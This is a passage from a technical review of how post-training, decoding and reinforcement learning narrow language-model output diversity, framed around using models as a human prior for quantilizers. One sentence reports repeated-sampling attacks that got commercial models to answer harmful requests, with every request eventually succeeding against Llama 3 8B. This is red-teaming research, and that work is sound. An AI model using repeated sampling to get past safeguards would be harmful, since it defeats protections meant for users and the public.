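When the model could reason before answering, recall rose by 20 points for rare facts and 11 points for popular ones. Reinforcement learning can also recover some hard-to-recall facts.

These results conflict with Li's less than they seem to. Even a little-visited Wikipedia page is prominent compared with a computer scientist whose work has 10 to 50 citations, and Li found that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters couldn't reliably name such a person's field and one real piece of their work. For moderately rare facts, then, how likely a large model is to give the fact depends largely on the prompt. The same fact can be unlikely after a bare question and very likely after the right paragraph, so a human prior may contain things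 that a plain prompt seldom brings out.

None of this measures rare ideas directly. A model has to store a date, but it might assemble an unusual argument from common parts. An argument also has no agreed right answer to check the model's probability against.

### Extreme values in continuous data

Unlike language models, many generators of images and other continuous data draw random noise, usually from a normal (Gaussian) distribution, and pass it through a trained function. *Parsimonious Generative Machine Learning for Non-Gaussian Tail Modeling* (Yan, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) describes adversarial networks, diffusion models and several other types this way. The method has trouble with heavy tails, where extreme values are far more common than under a normal distribution, as with daily returns on financial markets.

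The function's steepness sets the limit. Suppose it turns a noise value of 0 into an output of 0, and its slope never exceeds 2. An output above 20 then requires a noise value above 10, which a standard normal distribution produces about once in 10^23 draws. The table compares this maximum probability with the probability under a heavy-tailed distribution, Student's t with three degrees of freedom.

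| Output | Frequency in the heavy-tailed data | Highest possible frequency with slope 2 | Average slope needed to match the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Above 10 | 1 in 940 | 1 in 3.5 million | 3.3 |
| Above 20 | 1 in 7,300 | 1 in 10^23 | 5.5 |
| Above 40 | 1 in 58,000 | 1 in 10^88 | 9.7 |

A slope of 2 is more than enough to match the ordinary spread of these data, whose standard deviation is about 1.7. But the slope needed keeps rising further out, so a function with a maximum slope can't match the data everywhere. A smooth function can avoid this problem if it gets steeper without limit, as an exponential does. A trained network made of linear layers and ReLU units (which replace negative numbers with zero) can't, because it always has a maximum slope, which more training can raise but not remove.

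Heavy-tailed variants change either the function or the noise. Yan and colleagues designed a function that steepens, Y = μ + σZ(u^Z/4 + v^(−Z)/4 + 1), where Z is normal noise and u and v control the right and left tails. At u = v = 1 the output is normally distributed. With u = 2, v = 1, μ = 0 and σ = 1, a noise value of 1 becomes 1.75 instead of 1.5, while a noise value of 4 becomes 21 instead of 6, so the middle hardly changes while the right tail stretches. In their tests on financial returns, this function did well against the more complicated formulas analysts normally use.

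The other approach starts from noise that already has a heavy tail. If the probability that the noise exceeds x falls as x^(−10), a function that grows in proportion to its input produces outputs whose tail falls at the same rate. A function that grows as the square of its input produces a tail that falls as x^(−5), and one that grows as the fourth power produces a tail that falls as x^(−2.5).

Pixels have a fixed range, so this limit matters less for photographs than for rainfall, insurance losses or market crashes. Steepness still matters for rare kinds of image, because a function has to change abruptly to produce a small cluster of outputs well away from the rest. If it changes gradually, it fills the gap with in-between cases that the data don't contain. Language models don't transform noise, so the limit doesn't apply to them.

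### What decoding removes

Decoding is the step that draws tokens from a model's probabilities. Most decoding programs alter those probabilities first, which would make even a base model with perfect probabilities lose rare outputs.

The most common adjustment is temperature, which raises each token's probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results to add up to one. At T = 1 nothing changes. At T = 0.6, a token 50 times less likely than the top one becomes 50^(1/0.6), or about 680, times less likely. These ratios multiply along a text. If an unusual argument needs five such tokens where the obvious text takes the top token each time, it goes from about 310 million times less likely than the obvious text to about 140 trillion times less likely.

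Top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p and deletes the others. If five tokens have probabilities of 60%, 25%, 10%, 4% and 1%, then p = 0.9 keeps the first three, and the last two can't appear. Suppose the deleted tokens hold 2% of the probability at each step and the model's probabilities are right. Then only about one in 24,000 human texts of 500 tokens would contain no deleted token, and all the others would have a probability of exactly zero. Most of these excluded texts have close paraphrases that can still be generated, so fewer ideas are lost than wordings, but an idea that depends on one unlikely word at one point can disappear altogether.

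Developers accept this because the least likely tokens include most of the mistakes. Cao and colleagues found that lowering the temperature brought the entropy of a model's text closer to its loss on human text, but also raised that loss, so the model covered human writing less well. The temperature that balanced the two effects was about the same for small and large models, which suggests that developers can't expect to drop the adjustment as models grow. Cao and colleagues also prove that a correction could in principle avoid raising the loss by adjusting each token's probability according to how uncertain the text after it would be. They call this impractical because it needs a separate predictor for every possible token at every step.

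A developer who wants a human prior can still sample at temperature 1 without deleting any outputs, and accept the extra errors. Selection can't restore a deleted output, because a quantilizer only multiplies the probabilities in its base distribution, and a deleted output has probability zero.

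## How much variety does preference training remove, and at which stage?

In theory, reward training concentrates probability, but we can't work out from the formulas how much variety real models lose or at which step of post-training. Researchers study both questions by sampling several answers to the same prompt and scoring how much the answers differ, so their findings depend heavily on what they count as a difference.

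### How researchers measure variety

Most studies compare answers by meaning. An embedding model such as Sentence-BERT turns a text into a list of numbers, and texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The cosine similarity of two lists is 1 when they point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. The embedding distance of a set of answers is 1 minus the average similarity over all pairs.

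The Vendi score turns the same similarities into an effective number of distinct answers. For K answers, the similarities form a K × K table. Dividing every entry by K gives a table whose eigenvalues λ add up to one, and the score is exp(−Σ λ log λ). Sixteen identical answers score 1, and sixteen unrelated ones score 16. If fifteen answers are identical and one is unrelated to them, the Vendi score is 1.26 and the embedding distance is 0.125. Some studies also count the distinct short word sequences in the answers, or use a classifier to estimate how often one answer implies or contradicts another.

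The natural standard for these measures is people's judgement of how different the answers are, which is expensive to collect. Two studies of post-training cite Tevet and Berant (2021) on how well automatic measures match that judgement. *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues, 2023) cites it as evidence that the measures align well with human judgement, while *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) cites it for the point that they lag behind. Both can be true, since a measure can broadly follow human judgement and still miss much of what people notice. Differences between research answers may be especially hard to measure, because two proofs with different key ideas can share nearly all their vocabulary, and an embedding model may place them close together.

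### Early evidence from summaries

Kirk and colleagues made an early comparison of training stages with LLaMA 7B, a base model with 7 billion parameters. They first fine-tuned it on Reddit posts with human-written summaries, then trained it further with RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback), using a reward model fitted to people's choices between summaries. For each of 500 posts, they sampled 16 summaries from the fine-tuned model and 16 from the RLHF model, all at temperature 1.

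After RLHF, summaries of the same post were much more alike in wording and embedding distance. Summaries of different posts also became more alike, but less so. The classifier for implications and contradictions showed no meaningful difference, and neither did initial tests on instruction following, where the answers are much longer. Kirk and colleagues suspect that their measures work poorly on long texts.

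They also tried to restore variety by strengthening the KL penalty, measured here from the fine-tuned model, but variety within each post fell further. The tilting formula predicts the opposite, so training probably didn't reach the optimum the formula describes.

A side experiment tested a form of mild optimization. Instead of training on the reward model, the researchers drew 16 summaries of each post from the fine-tuned model and kept the one with the highest reward, which is the cruder form of quantilizer with q = 1/16. GPT-4, acting as the judge, preferred these summaries to the RLHF model's. Across different posts, the selected summaries were about as varied as the fine-tuned model's, or more so. Selecting with the reward model therefore didn't produce the sameness across posts that training on it did. On instruction following, though, RLHF gave better answers than selection.

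All of these comparisons start from the fine-tuned model. Kirk and colleagues didn't measure the base model's variety, so their study can't show how much of it supervised fine-tuning had removed. *Attributing Mode Collapse in the fine-tuning of Large Language Models* followed a series of models through each stage of training. It found that supervised and reward-based training affect variety differently, and that the effects on next-token predictions differ from those on whole outputs.

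### The same answers from different models

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected 26,000 real user queries that have no single correct answer, such as requests for ideas, and sorted them into 6 categories and 17 subcategories. They found that a single model tends to repeat itself and that different models also give strikingly similar answers. They regard the similarity between models as the more pronounced effect. The paper won a Best Paper Award at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, according to the University of Washington's Allen School (2026).

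The blog ClawSouls describes an example from the paper in which researchers asked 25 models to write a metaphor about time, 50 times each. The blog claims that all 1,250 answers compared time to either a river or a weaver, though this account is second-hand and may overstate how uniform the answers were. Many people would presumably also compare time to a river, so a good imitator should give that answer often. Finding out whether the models produce less common metaphors too rarely would require a sample of human answers to the same prompt.

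Similarity between models still matters for a human prior, because pooling samples from several developers' models does little to recover missing ideas if the models have lost the same ones. The comparison doesn't show why the models are similar. They could have converged because they learned from the same web text, because they trained on each other's outputs, or because raters at different companies have similar tastes.

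The dataset also has 31,250 human annotations, with 25 people judging each example. Language models and reward models matched human ratings less well on answers that divided the annotators, even when the answers were similar in overall quality. An unusual research idea is likely to divide raters, so the reward may be least reliable on the outputs that a mild optimizer most needs to keep.

### Following one model family through post-training

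Karouzos and colleagues studied Olmo 3, a family of open models whose developers released a copy of the model after each stage of post-training. All 13 of the models they tested have 7 billion parameters and descend from the same base model, along three lines:

- The Think models learned to reason step by step before answering. Their supervised fine-tuning used about 2.3 million examples written by two other models, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. Preference training with DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable tasks followed.
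- The Instruct models went through the same three stages but answer directly. Their supervised examples came from more sources, including several GPT models.
- The RL-Zero models skipped the first two stages, and their developers applied reinforcement learning directly to the base model.

The researchers drew 16 answers per prompt on 15 tasks, including summaries, programs, maths problems, stories and questions about contested values. They removed the Think models' reasoning and compared only the final answers. The table gives the average embedding distance after each stage as a share of the base model's.

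| Stage | Think | Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 38% | 62% |
| After DPO | 34% | 39% |
| After reinforcement learning | 38% | 34% |

Supervised fine-tuning removed 62% of the base model's variety in the Think line and 38% in the Instruct line, while preference training removed 4% and 23%. The RL-Zero models kept 93% on average. The mean embedding distance fell from 0.32 in the base model to 0.12 and 0.11 in the finished Think and Instruct models, and the Vendi score fell from about 3.4 to 1.8.

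On story prompts, the trained model used more varied wording but told more similar stories. The measure of distinct word runs rose from 0.23 in the base model to 0.80 in the Think model, while embedding distance fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Checking only the wording would have suggested that training had increased variety.

Supervised fine-tuning removed variety with one dataset and restored some of it with another, which complicates reading the table as evidence that this stage causes most of the loss. The developers began fine-tuning the Instruct line from the fine-tuned Think model, not from the base model, and variety rose in that step from 38% to 62% of the base level. Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference to the broader data, though they note that retraining an already collapsed model may have its own effects. No experiment changed only the data.

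The other complication is the source of the data. Supervised fine-tuning minimizes the forward KL to its examples, so it should cover whatever variety they contain. The Think model's examples came from two reasoning models that had already been through reward training, and a student that imitates them faithfully will inherit their narrowness. Some of the variety that seems to be lost in the supervised stage may therefore have been lost earlier, when the teachers were trained. The 13 models in the study don't include the teachers, so this is a guess, but it would reconcile the Olmo 3 results with those of Kirk and colleagues, whose supervised examples came from people.

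How much variety preference training removes also depends on the earlier training. DPO removed about 37% of the remaining variety in the Instruct line and about 11% in the Think line. Karouzos and colleagues suggest that when a model has already collapsed, the preferred and rejected answers look much the same, so DPO has little difference to learn from. DPO slightly increased variety on a few maths and programming tasks.

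### Why the RL-Zero result is less reassuring than it looks

The 93% figure is weak evidence that reinforcement learning is harmless when developers skip the earlier stages, because most RL-Zero models improved little, and a model that has barely changed can be expected to keep its variety. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, the base model answered 56% correctly at the first attempt, the RL-Zero models between 50% and 61%, and the finished Think model 93%. The RL-Zero runs had no KL penalty, so in theory they could have collapsed completely, but they presumably stopped long before that point.

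The one exception was an RL-Zero model trained longer on code. Its first-attempt success on HumanEval, a set of programming problems, rose from 1.6% to 66.5%, and the embedding distance between its answers was 0.44, compared with 0.41 for the base model. Its correct programs were more alike, with a distance of 0.07 compared with 0.12 for the base model, but the base model solved so few problems that this comparison is weak.

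The type of reward also mattered. Models trained with rewards for following instructions kept 99% of the base model's variety on average, and models trained with pass-or-fail rewards for code kept 88%.

Karouzos and colleagues also tested whether the reasoning before the Think models' answers made those answers alike. When they suppressed the reasoning, accuracy dropped sharply, and they concluded that variety didn't recover on any task. Variety did barely change or fall on most tasks, but their results for summaries don't fit the conclusion. For Reddit posts, the finished Think model's embedding distance rose from 0.16 to 0.32 without reasoning, close to the base model's 0.35, and it roughly doubled on two sets of news articles. The summaries also got much worse, so some of the added variety may come from poor writing.

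### Removing wrong answers and narrowing the right ones

When a model stops making mistakes, its answers become more alike, and that lost variety isn't worth recovering. Karouzos and colleagues tried to separate this effect from a real loss of ideas. On six tasks with checkable answers, they calculated the embedding distance among all 16 answers and then among only the correct ones.

On GSM8K, the base model scored 0.172 on all answers and 0.135 on the correct ones, while the finished Think model scored 0.051 and 0.050. Removing the base model's mistakes accounts for about 30% of the drop across all answers, and narrowing among correct answers accounts for the other 70%. The paper's estimate of the share due to narrowing varies greatly by task, from 57–64% on maths and 83% on a test of following precise instructions to 38% on one set of programming problems and under 10% on HumanEval.

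The comparison is imperfect because the calculation includes a prompt only if the model gave at least two correct answers to it. The base model is therefore scored mostly on easier problems and the trained model on a wider range. Correct answers to a maths problem share the same final number, so the measure compares their explanations. It may score two wordings of one method as more different than two methods worded similarly.

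For a human prior, narrowing is a loss only when it happens among good answers. Among correct answers to GSM8K, the effective number of distinct answers was 1.7 for the base model and between 1.3 and 1.8 for the trained models. The difference is small, but GSM8K covers school maths, where there are few ways to be right.

Stories and contested questions have no checker, so nobody can split the loss in the same way. The Think model lost 78% of the base model's variety on PRISM, a set of questions about values. On stories, the effective number of distinct answers fell from 6.9 in the base model to 2.6 in the finished models of both lines, yet a language model judge chose the finished models' stories over the base model's more than 97% of the time. One would expect both results if raters reward a reliable formula.

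### Models that vary more than people

The Olmo 3 percentages are all relative to the base model, but a human prior has to match people. Cao and colleagues found that base-model text becomes more uncertain than human text as it gets longer, so post-training may remove some variety that people never had.

In *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs*, Skobelev, Fithian and Han (2026) compared models directly with people. They divided the model's collision probability, the chance that two independent answers to the same prompt match, by the human one. A ratio above 1 means that the model repeats itself more than people do, and a ratio below 1 means that its answers vary more than theirs. For example, if 80% of people give one answer and 20% another, the human collision probability is 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. A model that splits its answers 95 to 5 then has a ratio of 1.33, and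 one that splits them 60 to 40 has a ratio of 0.76.

The researchers tested four instruction-tuned models with 2 to 4 billion parameters. On three large opinion surveys, three of the models had median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. On programming problems, where they measured how similar the programs' structures were, the ratios ranged from 0.74 to 1.64, so some models varied more than human programmers. Further supervised training on human answers moved ratios above and below 1 closer to 1.

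Their mathematics shows why the error can go either way. Averaged over many training runs, the gap between the model's collision probability and people's is the sum of three terms: the variance of the model's probabilities from run to run, the squared size of its average error, and twice the overlap between that error and the true probabilities. The first two can't be negative, so they make the model more repetitive. The overlap is negative when the model underestimates common answers, and it can outweigh the other two terms. For the model that splits 60 to 40 in every run, the variance is zero, the squared error is 0.08 and the overlap term is −0.24. The total is −0.16, which equals the model's collision probability of 0.52 minus people's 0.68.

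Skobelev and colleagues also prove that the gap is never larger than the square root of the forward KL from people to the model, so a model that predicts human answers nearly perfectly must have nearly human variety. But a model with human variety may still give the wrong answers, or the right answers in the wrong proportions. For example, if people give one answer 80% of the time and another 20% of the time, a model that swaps those percentages has a ratio of exactly 1.

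### Losing the ability to take another view

Low variety on a plain prompt would matter less if the model gave the missing answers when asked for them. A proposal in earlier work on quantilizers is to prompt a model to describe how an extremely capable person would act. This assumes that the model can adopt a perspective when asked.

Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested this ability during training. Their questions described everyday decisions with two reasonable options, one for each side of a cultural difference such as individualism and collectivism. They trained copies of GPT-4.1 mini, Llama-3.1 and Gemma-4 towards one side, using supervised fine-tuning on all three models, DPO on GPT-4.1 mini and RLHF on Llama-3.1.

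Under supervised fine-tuning, models almost always chose the trained side on new questions within a small fraction of the first pass through the data. As training went on, they increasingly chose that side even when given a description of the opposite view and told to answer according to it. Weakening the KL penalty made this worse in both RLHF and DPO. Some models that no longer picked the opposite option could still argue for it in their own words, but further training weakened that ability too.

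The models failed mostly because they didn't recognize which of the two options expressed a given view. When the researchers asked them to identify that option, they usually answered incorrectly on the same questions where they failed to follow instructions. Fine-tuning them on these recognition questions alone restored much of the lost ability and largely preserved their new default. The knowledge was evidently still recoverable, though prompting no longer elicited it.

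Dierking and colleagues don't claim that commercial models behave this way, since developers train those models for many goals at once. But their experiment shows that post-training can make a perspective hard to reach even when the user describes it. A researcher's unconventional approach is harder to reach than a collectivist's perspective, because few users could describe the approach well enough to ask for it.

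### What sixteen samples can detect

None of these measurements is sensitive to very rare answers. A kind of answer with a frequency of 1 in 1,000 has about a 1.6% chance (1 − 0.999^16) of appearing at least once in 16 draws. Even if it appears once and is completely unlike the others, it raises the Vendi score of a set of otherwise identical answers only from 1 to 1.26. Removing it from the model entirely would therefore lower the average score over many prompts by about 0.004. A 95% chance of seeing such an answer at least once would require about 3,000 draws per prompt.

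Pooling the prompts doesn't help much. Five hundred prompts with 16 answers each give 8,000 answers, and a kind that occurs once in 1,000 answers would appear eight times on average. If training halved its frequency, it would appear four times on average, but an unchanged model would also produce four or fewer about one time in ten. Someone would also have to recognize all of those answers as the same rare kind.

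The drop in variety among common answers doesn't show whether rare answers were lost either. Suppose a base model gives five completely different kinds of answer with the shares in the table. In a large sample, its Vendi score would be 3.4, about the average for the Olmo 3 base model. Two hypothetical trained models both score 1.8, about the average after post-training. In one, training has sharpened the distribution by raising every probability to the power 2.65 and rescaling. In the other, the common answers have changed in almost the same way, but the rare answer has kept its share.

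| Kind of answer | Base model | Everything sharpened | Rare answer kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 82.4% | 82.3% |
| B | 25% | 13.1% | 13.1% |
| C | 15% | 3.4% | 3.4% |
| D | 9.9% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
| Rare | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 17 million | 1 in 1,000 |
| Vendi score | 3.4 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

The same measured loss could therefore occur whether the rare answer is unchanged or almost gone. The outcome depends on how the reward treats that answer, which these studies haven't yet measured. The collision ratio has the same weakness because it squares each probability. If ten common answers cover 99% of what people say and a thousand rare ones share the rest, a model that drops all the rare ones has a ratio of 1.02, which looks almost perfect.

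Sampling settings also reduce variety. Karouzos and colleagues drew all their answers at temperature 0.6 and top-p 0.95. The base model's embedding distance was on average 11% lower at these settings than at its recommended ones. That drop is small compared with the losses from post-training, but the recommended settings also exclude unlikely tokens, so neither measurement reflects the base model's full distribution.

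### Which model could serve as a human prior

Of the models in these studies, the base model is the best candidate for a human prior. It is trained to predict what people write, so it avoids the narrowing that comes from teachers' examples, raters and rewards. Even when sampled at temperature 1 without truncation, it would still have the errors of predictive training.

The base model's drawback is that most of its outputs are worse. On Reddit posts, a judge model preferred the Olmo 3 base model's summaries to the reference summaries only 26% of the time, compared with 78% for the finished Instruct model. A quantilizer built on the base model would have to use some of its selection to discard outputs that a preference-trained model would rarely produce.

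Skobelev and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning on human answers brings variety closer to the human level, so a base model fine-tuned on, say, researchers' notebooks could remain a reasonable imitation of people. The examples must be written by people, and there must be enough of them. Many instruction datasets, such as the Olmo 3 Think data, don't qualify because other models wrote them.

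An RL-Zero model keeps most of the measured variety and is sometimes more capable, but its developers trained it towards a reward without a KL penalty. Nothing therefore limits how much likelier a harmful action has become than it was under the base model, and a quantilizer's guarantee would be weaker by the same unknown factor.

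## Can the rare outputs still be reached by drawing more samples?

A kind of answer that never appears in 16 samples may still appear in 10,000. On tasks where a program can check each answer, researchers can draw many more samples to test whether training has removed rare answers or only made them rarer. They report the result as pass@k, the probability that at least one of k sampled answers is correct.

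If each answer to a problem is correct with probability p, independently of the others, all k answers are wrong with probability (1 − p)^k. Pass@k, the chance that at least one is correct, is therefore 1 − (1 − p)^k, and a benchmark's score is the average over its problems. In practice, researchers draw n answers per problem, count the correct ones, and calculate the chance that a random k of the n would include at least one correct answer. Pass@k assumes a perfect checker, so it measures whether the k answers include a correct one, but not whether an imperfect score would select it.

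### How a less accurate model can solve more problems

Suppose a benchmark has 70 ordinary problems and 30 unusual ones. A base model solves the ordinary ones 15% of the time and the unusual ones 1%. Reinforcement learning raises the success rate on ordinary problems to 60% but lowers it on unusual ones to 0.01%.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10.8% | 42.0% |
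| 4 | 34.6% | 68.2% |
| 16 | 69.3% | 70.0% |
| 64 | 84.2% | 70.2% |
| 256 | 97.7% | 70.8% |

The trained model is four times as accurate on one attempt, but it solves few problems beyond the ordinary ones. Once p, the chance of solving a problem in one attempt, is well above 1/k, the model is almost certain to solve it within k attempts, and raising p further adds almost nothing to the score. At large k, the score therefore depends almost entirely on problems where p is around 1/k or smaller, which is why pass@k can show a thinning tail when average accuracy does not.

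### Why success grows as a power law

For a single problem, the chance that none of k samples succeeds falls exponentially with k. Averaged over a benchmark, it often falls much more slowly, as a power of k. *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues, 2025) attributes the difference to the spread of success rates across problems.

Let f(p) be the density of problems with success rate p, and suppose that f(p) behaves like C · p^(b−1) for small p, where C and b are positive constants. Three steps then give the share of problems still unsolved after k attempts.

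1. The share is the integral of (1 − p)^k · f(p) over p. For small p, (1 − p)^k is close to exp(−pk).
2. At large k, only problems with small p remain unsolved, so the integral is close to that of exp(−pk) · C · p^(b−1).
3. Substituting u = pk takes k out of the integral and leaves C · Γ(b) · k^(−b), where Γ(b) is a number that depends only on b.

Two benchmarks with the same average accuracy can therefore have very different shares of problems left unsolved after repeated sampling. If every problem has p = 0.5, about one in a thousand remains unsolved after 10 attempts, and practically none after 100. If the success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average is still 0.5, but 9% of problems remain unsolved after 10 attempts and 1% after 100. When b is below 1, problems are concentrated near p = 0 and the unsolved share falls even more slowly. Halving it takes four times as many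 samples at b = 0.5 and ten times as many at b = 0.3.

Schaeffer and colleagues also prove the converse under mild conditions, that if a benchmark follows a power law, its success rates must have this shape near zero. They checked the explanation on Pythia language models solving 128 maths problems and on attempts to make commercial models answer 159 harmful requests. Llama 3 8B Instruct was an exception because its resistance fell faster than any power law. Every request succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there was no group of requests with very small success rates to slow the decline.

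Under a power law, drawing more samples always brings some gain. If a model could not solve some problems at all, its curve would eventually flatten, but a power law with a small exponent b also looks almost flat.

### Base models overtake trained ones

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compares models before and after reinforcement learning with pass-or-fail rewards. For mathematics, the training started from the base versions of LLaMA-3.1-8B and of Qwen2.5 with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters. For programming and visual reasoning, the starting models had already been instruction-tuned or trained on another model's answers, so those comparisons don't include a base model.

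The trained models led with one sample per problem (k = 1), but the starting models caught up and moved ahead as k reached the tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a benchmark of quantitative reasoning, the 32-billion-parameter base model led by about 9 points at k = 128. On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, the 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 at least once. The trained model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a batch of about 50 programming problems, the starting model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including one that the starting model missed.

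The researchers also trained Qwen2.5-7B themselves and tested it on 821 new competition problems at several points in training.

| Training steps | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (base model) | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Most of the gain in accuracy came in the first 150 steps, while coverage hardly changed. Over the next 300 steps, accuracy rose by three points and coverage fell by more than four. That run used GRPO, but not all the algorithms lost coverage. Of the six the researchers compared, three matched or slightly beat the base model at k = 256 on these problems, and all six beat it on an easier set, MATH500. The results were more mixed than the researchers' claim that base models consistently do better suggests.

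These runs had no KL penalty. Adding a weak one left accuracy about the same but made pass@128 much lower. This is the opposite of what the tilting formula predicts, and it resembles what Kirk and colleagues found with summaries. Raising the trained model's temperature until its outputs were as uncertain as the base model's recovered only a little of the lost coverage. A higher temperature would largely undo simple sharpening, so training had done more than sharpen the model's distribution.

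Lucky guesses complicate the results in mathematics. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so a model that guessed uniformly at random would find the right one within 1,024 attempts 64% of the time. The base model gives more varied wrong answers, which makes it more likely to guess correctly. Yue and colleagues read the successful solutions to the hardest AIME problems (those with success rates below 5%). The base model had valid reasoning for five of the six problems they could judge, and the trained model for four of six. They also removed 12 problems that the model could guess without reasoning, and the remaining 18 showed a similar trend. The base models also overtook the trained ones in programming, where a guess will hardly ever pass all the tests.

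The researchers concluded that the trained models' reasoning already existed in the base models. Part of their evidence was that the base model assigned fairly high probability to the trained model's solutions, but they tested this on only two problems. For a human prior, it matters more what happened to the solutions that only the base model found.

### What zero successes can prove

If a model fails to solve a problem in n attempts, its probability p of solving it in a single attempt may be zero or just small. The largest plausible p at 95% confidence is the one for which n failures in a row would happen 5% of the time. Solving (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n), which is close to 3/n when n is large.

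| Attempts without success | p could still be as high as |
|---|---|
| 16 | 17% |
| 64 | 4.6% |
| 128 | 2.3% |
| 1,024 | 0.29% |
| 3 million | 1 in a million |

No number of failed samples proves that an output has zero probability, and in practice the probability is zero only when the decoding rule removes tokens the output needs. Yue and colleagues sampled at temperature 0.6 with top-p 0.95, so some of their "unsolvable" problems may have solutions that only the removed tokens could produce.

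### Coverage can also grow

In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026) drew 1,024 answers per problem from two models before and after reinforcement learning on 48,000 maths problems. The models were Qwen3-14B, a base model, and Gemma-3-12B, an instruction-tuned one. The results for Qwen were mixed.

| Benchmark | Pass@1, base | Pass@1, trained | Pass@1024, base | Pass@1024, trained |
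|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 73.0% | 87.1% | 97.8% | 96.6% |
| AIME 2024 | 15.7% | 33.5% | 90.0% | 83.3% |
| AIME 2025 | 12.0% | 24.0% | 76.7% | 83.3% |
| CodeContests (programming) | 19.7% | 25.8% | 63.1% | 63.7% |
| BoxNet (planning) | 3.8% | 9.9% | 34.0% | 51.0% |

In BoxNet, a model must plan how to move coloured boxes to their targets, and the base model rarely succeeds. Maths training raised coverage from 34 to 51 problems out of 100. Gemma's coverage also rose, from 16 to 30 problems, although its accuracy on a single attempt fell from 9.1% to 7.3%. It lost 2,819 correct answers on problems that both versions solved and gained 1,011 on newly solved ones, so it had fewer correct answers spread over more problems. Gemma's coverage shrank on all three maths benchmarks.

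The same training can have opposite effects because it changes how often the model chooses each strategy. Cheng and colleagues analyse a simplified model that first picks a strategy and then carries it out. As the KL penalty becomes very small, training removes the strategies that didn't work on the training problems and keeps the relative proportions of the rest. Suppose the base model uses strategy A 90% of the time, B 9% and C 1%, and only B and C worked in training. The trained model will use B 90% of the time and C 10%. It is now ten times as likely to use C on a new problem that needs it, but it can't solve a problem that needs A. The formula is the same as for Dymetman's filtered model, but here the filter also applies to new problems, where nobody has checked whether it is appropriate. The proof relies on strong assumptions, including that the training problems have nothing in common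 in the model's internal representation.

The researchers also looked directly for changes in strategy by having a language model classify the methods in 16 answers from each model to each of 240 questions. The average number of distinct methods per question fell from 3.24 in the base model to 2.66 in the trained model, but 12.7% of the trained model's answers used a method that didn't appear among the base model's 16. In one programming problem, 11 of the trained model's 16 answers used binary search and none of the base model's did. The base model may still use binary search on that problem, since a method it used as often as 17% of the time could plausibly be missing from 16 answers.

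Zhai, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?*, claim that reinforcement learning does teach new abilities when a model can use tools. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to answer questions with a search tool, then gave the original and trained models 64 attempts at each of 100 questions that require two searches, where the first result determines what to search for next. The two models were about equally accurate on one attempt, but the trained model did better as the number of attempts grew. After 64 attempts, it had solved 81 questions and the original had solved 77.

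A margin of four questions is thin support for this claim. The trained agent gained five questions and lost one, and if gains and losses were equally likely, a split at least that uneven would occur about 22% of the time. On maths problems, which were not part of the training, three changed in each direction, which suggests how much of the change is noise. The paper defines expansion as solving a problem that the base agent can't solve at any budget, but after 64 failures, the base agent's chance of success per attempt could still be as high as 4.6%. The paper itself attributes the gain to a shift among the base model's existing strategies towards those that work.

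The comparison with supervised training is stronger. A third version of the model learned from expert demonstrations of the same 200 training questions and solved 73 of the two-search questions. The agent trained by reinforcement learning solved nine that the supervised version missed, and missed only one that the supervised version solved. A split that uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The demonstrations showed one way of searching per question, and copying them apparently made the model lose some of the other ways it had before.

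### Answers that training brings back within reach

Training can also make rare correct answers common. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train models to answer short factual questions without reasoning, rewarding only correct answers. They removed test questions about facts that appeared in training. On Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy rose from 21% to 34%, and two other models improved by similar amounts.

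The trained models often did as well with one or two answers as the originals did with 16 or 32. With 256 answers the gap had nearly closed, so the originals could usually produce the same facts, but much less often. To measure how accessible each fact was, the original model answered each question 128 times. Among the questions its most likely answer got wrong, training fixed about 52% of those it had answered correctly 9 to 16 times, but only 6–13% of those it had never answered correctly. On SimpleQA, a set of obscure questions that the original models got right about 4–5% of the time, accuracy barely changed.

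The most useful training examples were questions that the original model never answered correctly in 128 attempts. They made up about 18% of the training data, but training on them alone produced about 83% of the total gain. Some of the correct answers appeared during training, earned a reward and became more common. A correct answer is more likely to appear if the algorithm draws more answers per question. If it has a probability of 0.001, a group of 8 answers contains it about 0.8% of the time and a group of 32 about 3%. Yue and colleagues found that drawing 32 answers per problem instead of 8 slightly improved coverage. An answer that never appears in training earns no reward, and it loses probability whenever training makes other answers more likely.

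A trained model can make useful choices even if its own coverage has narrowed. In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) generated text by combining a base and a trained version of Qwen3-4B. They used the trained version's choice wherever the two disagreed about the most likely next token, which happened at about 4% of positions, and sampled from the base version everywhere else.

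| 120 AIME problems | Pass@1 | Pass@256 |
|---|---|---|
| Base version | 10.3% | 61.6% |
| Trained version | 19.8% | 61.4% |
| Trained version's choice where they disagree | 19.0% | 67.5% |
| Whole answers, 92% from the trained version | 19.0% | 61.5% |

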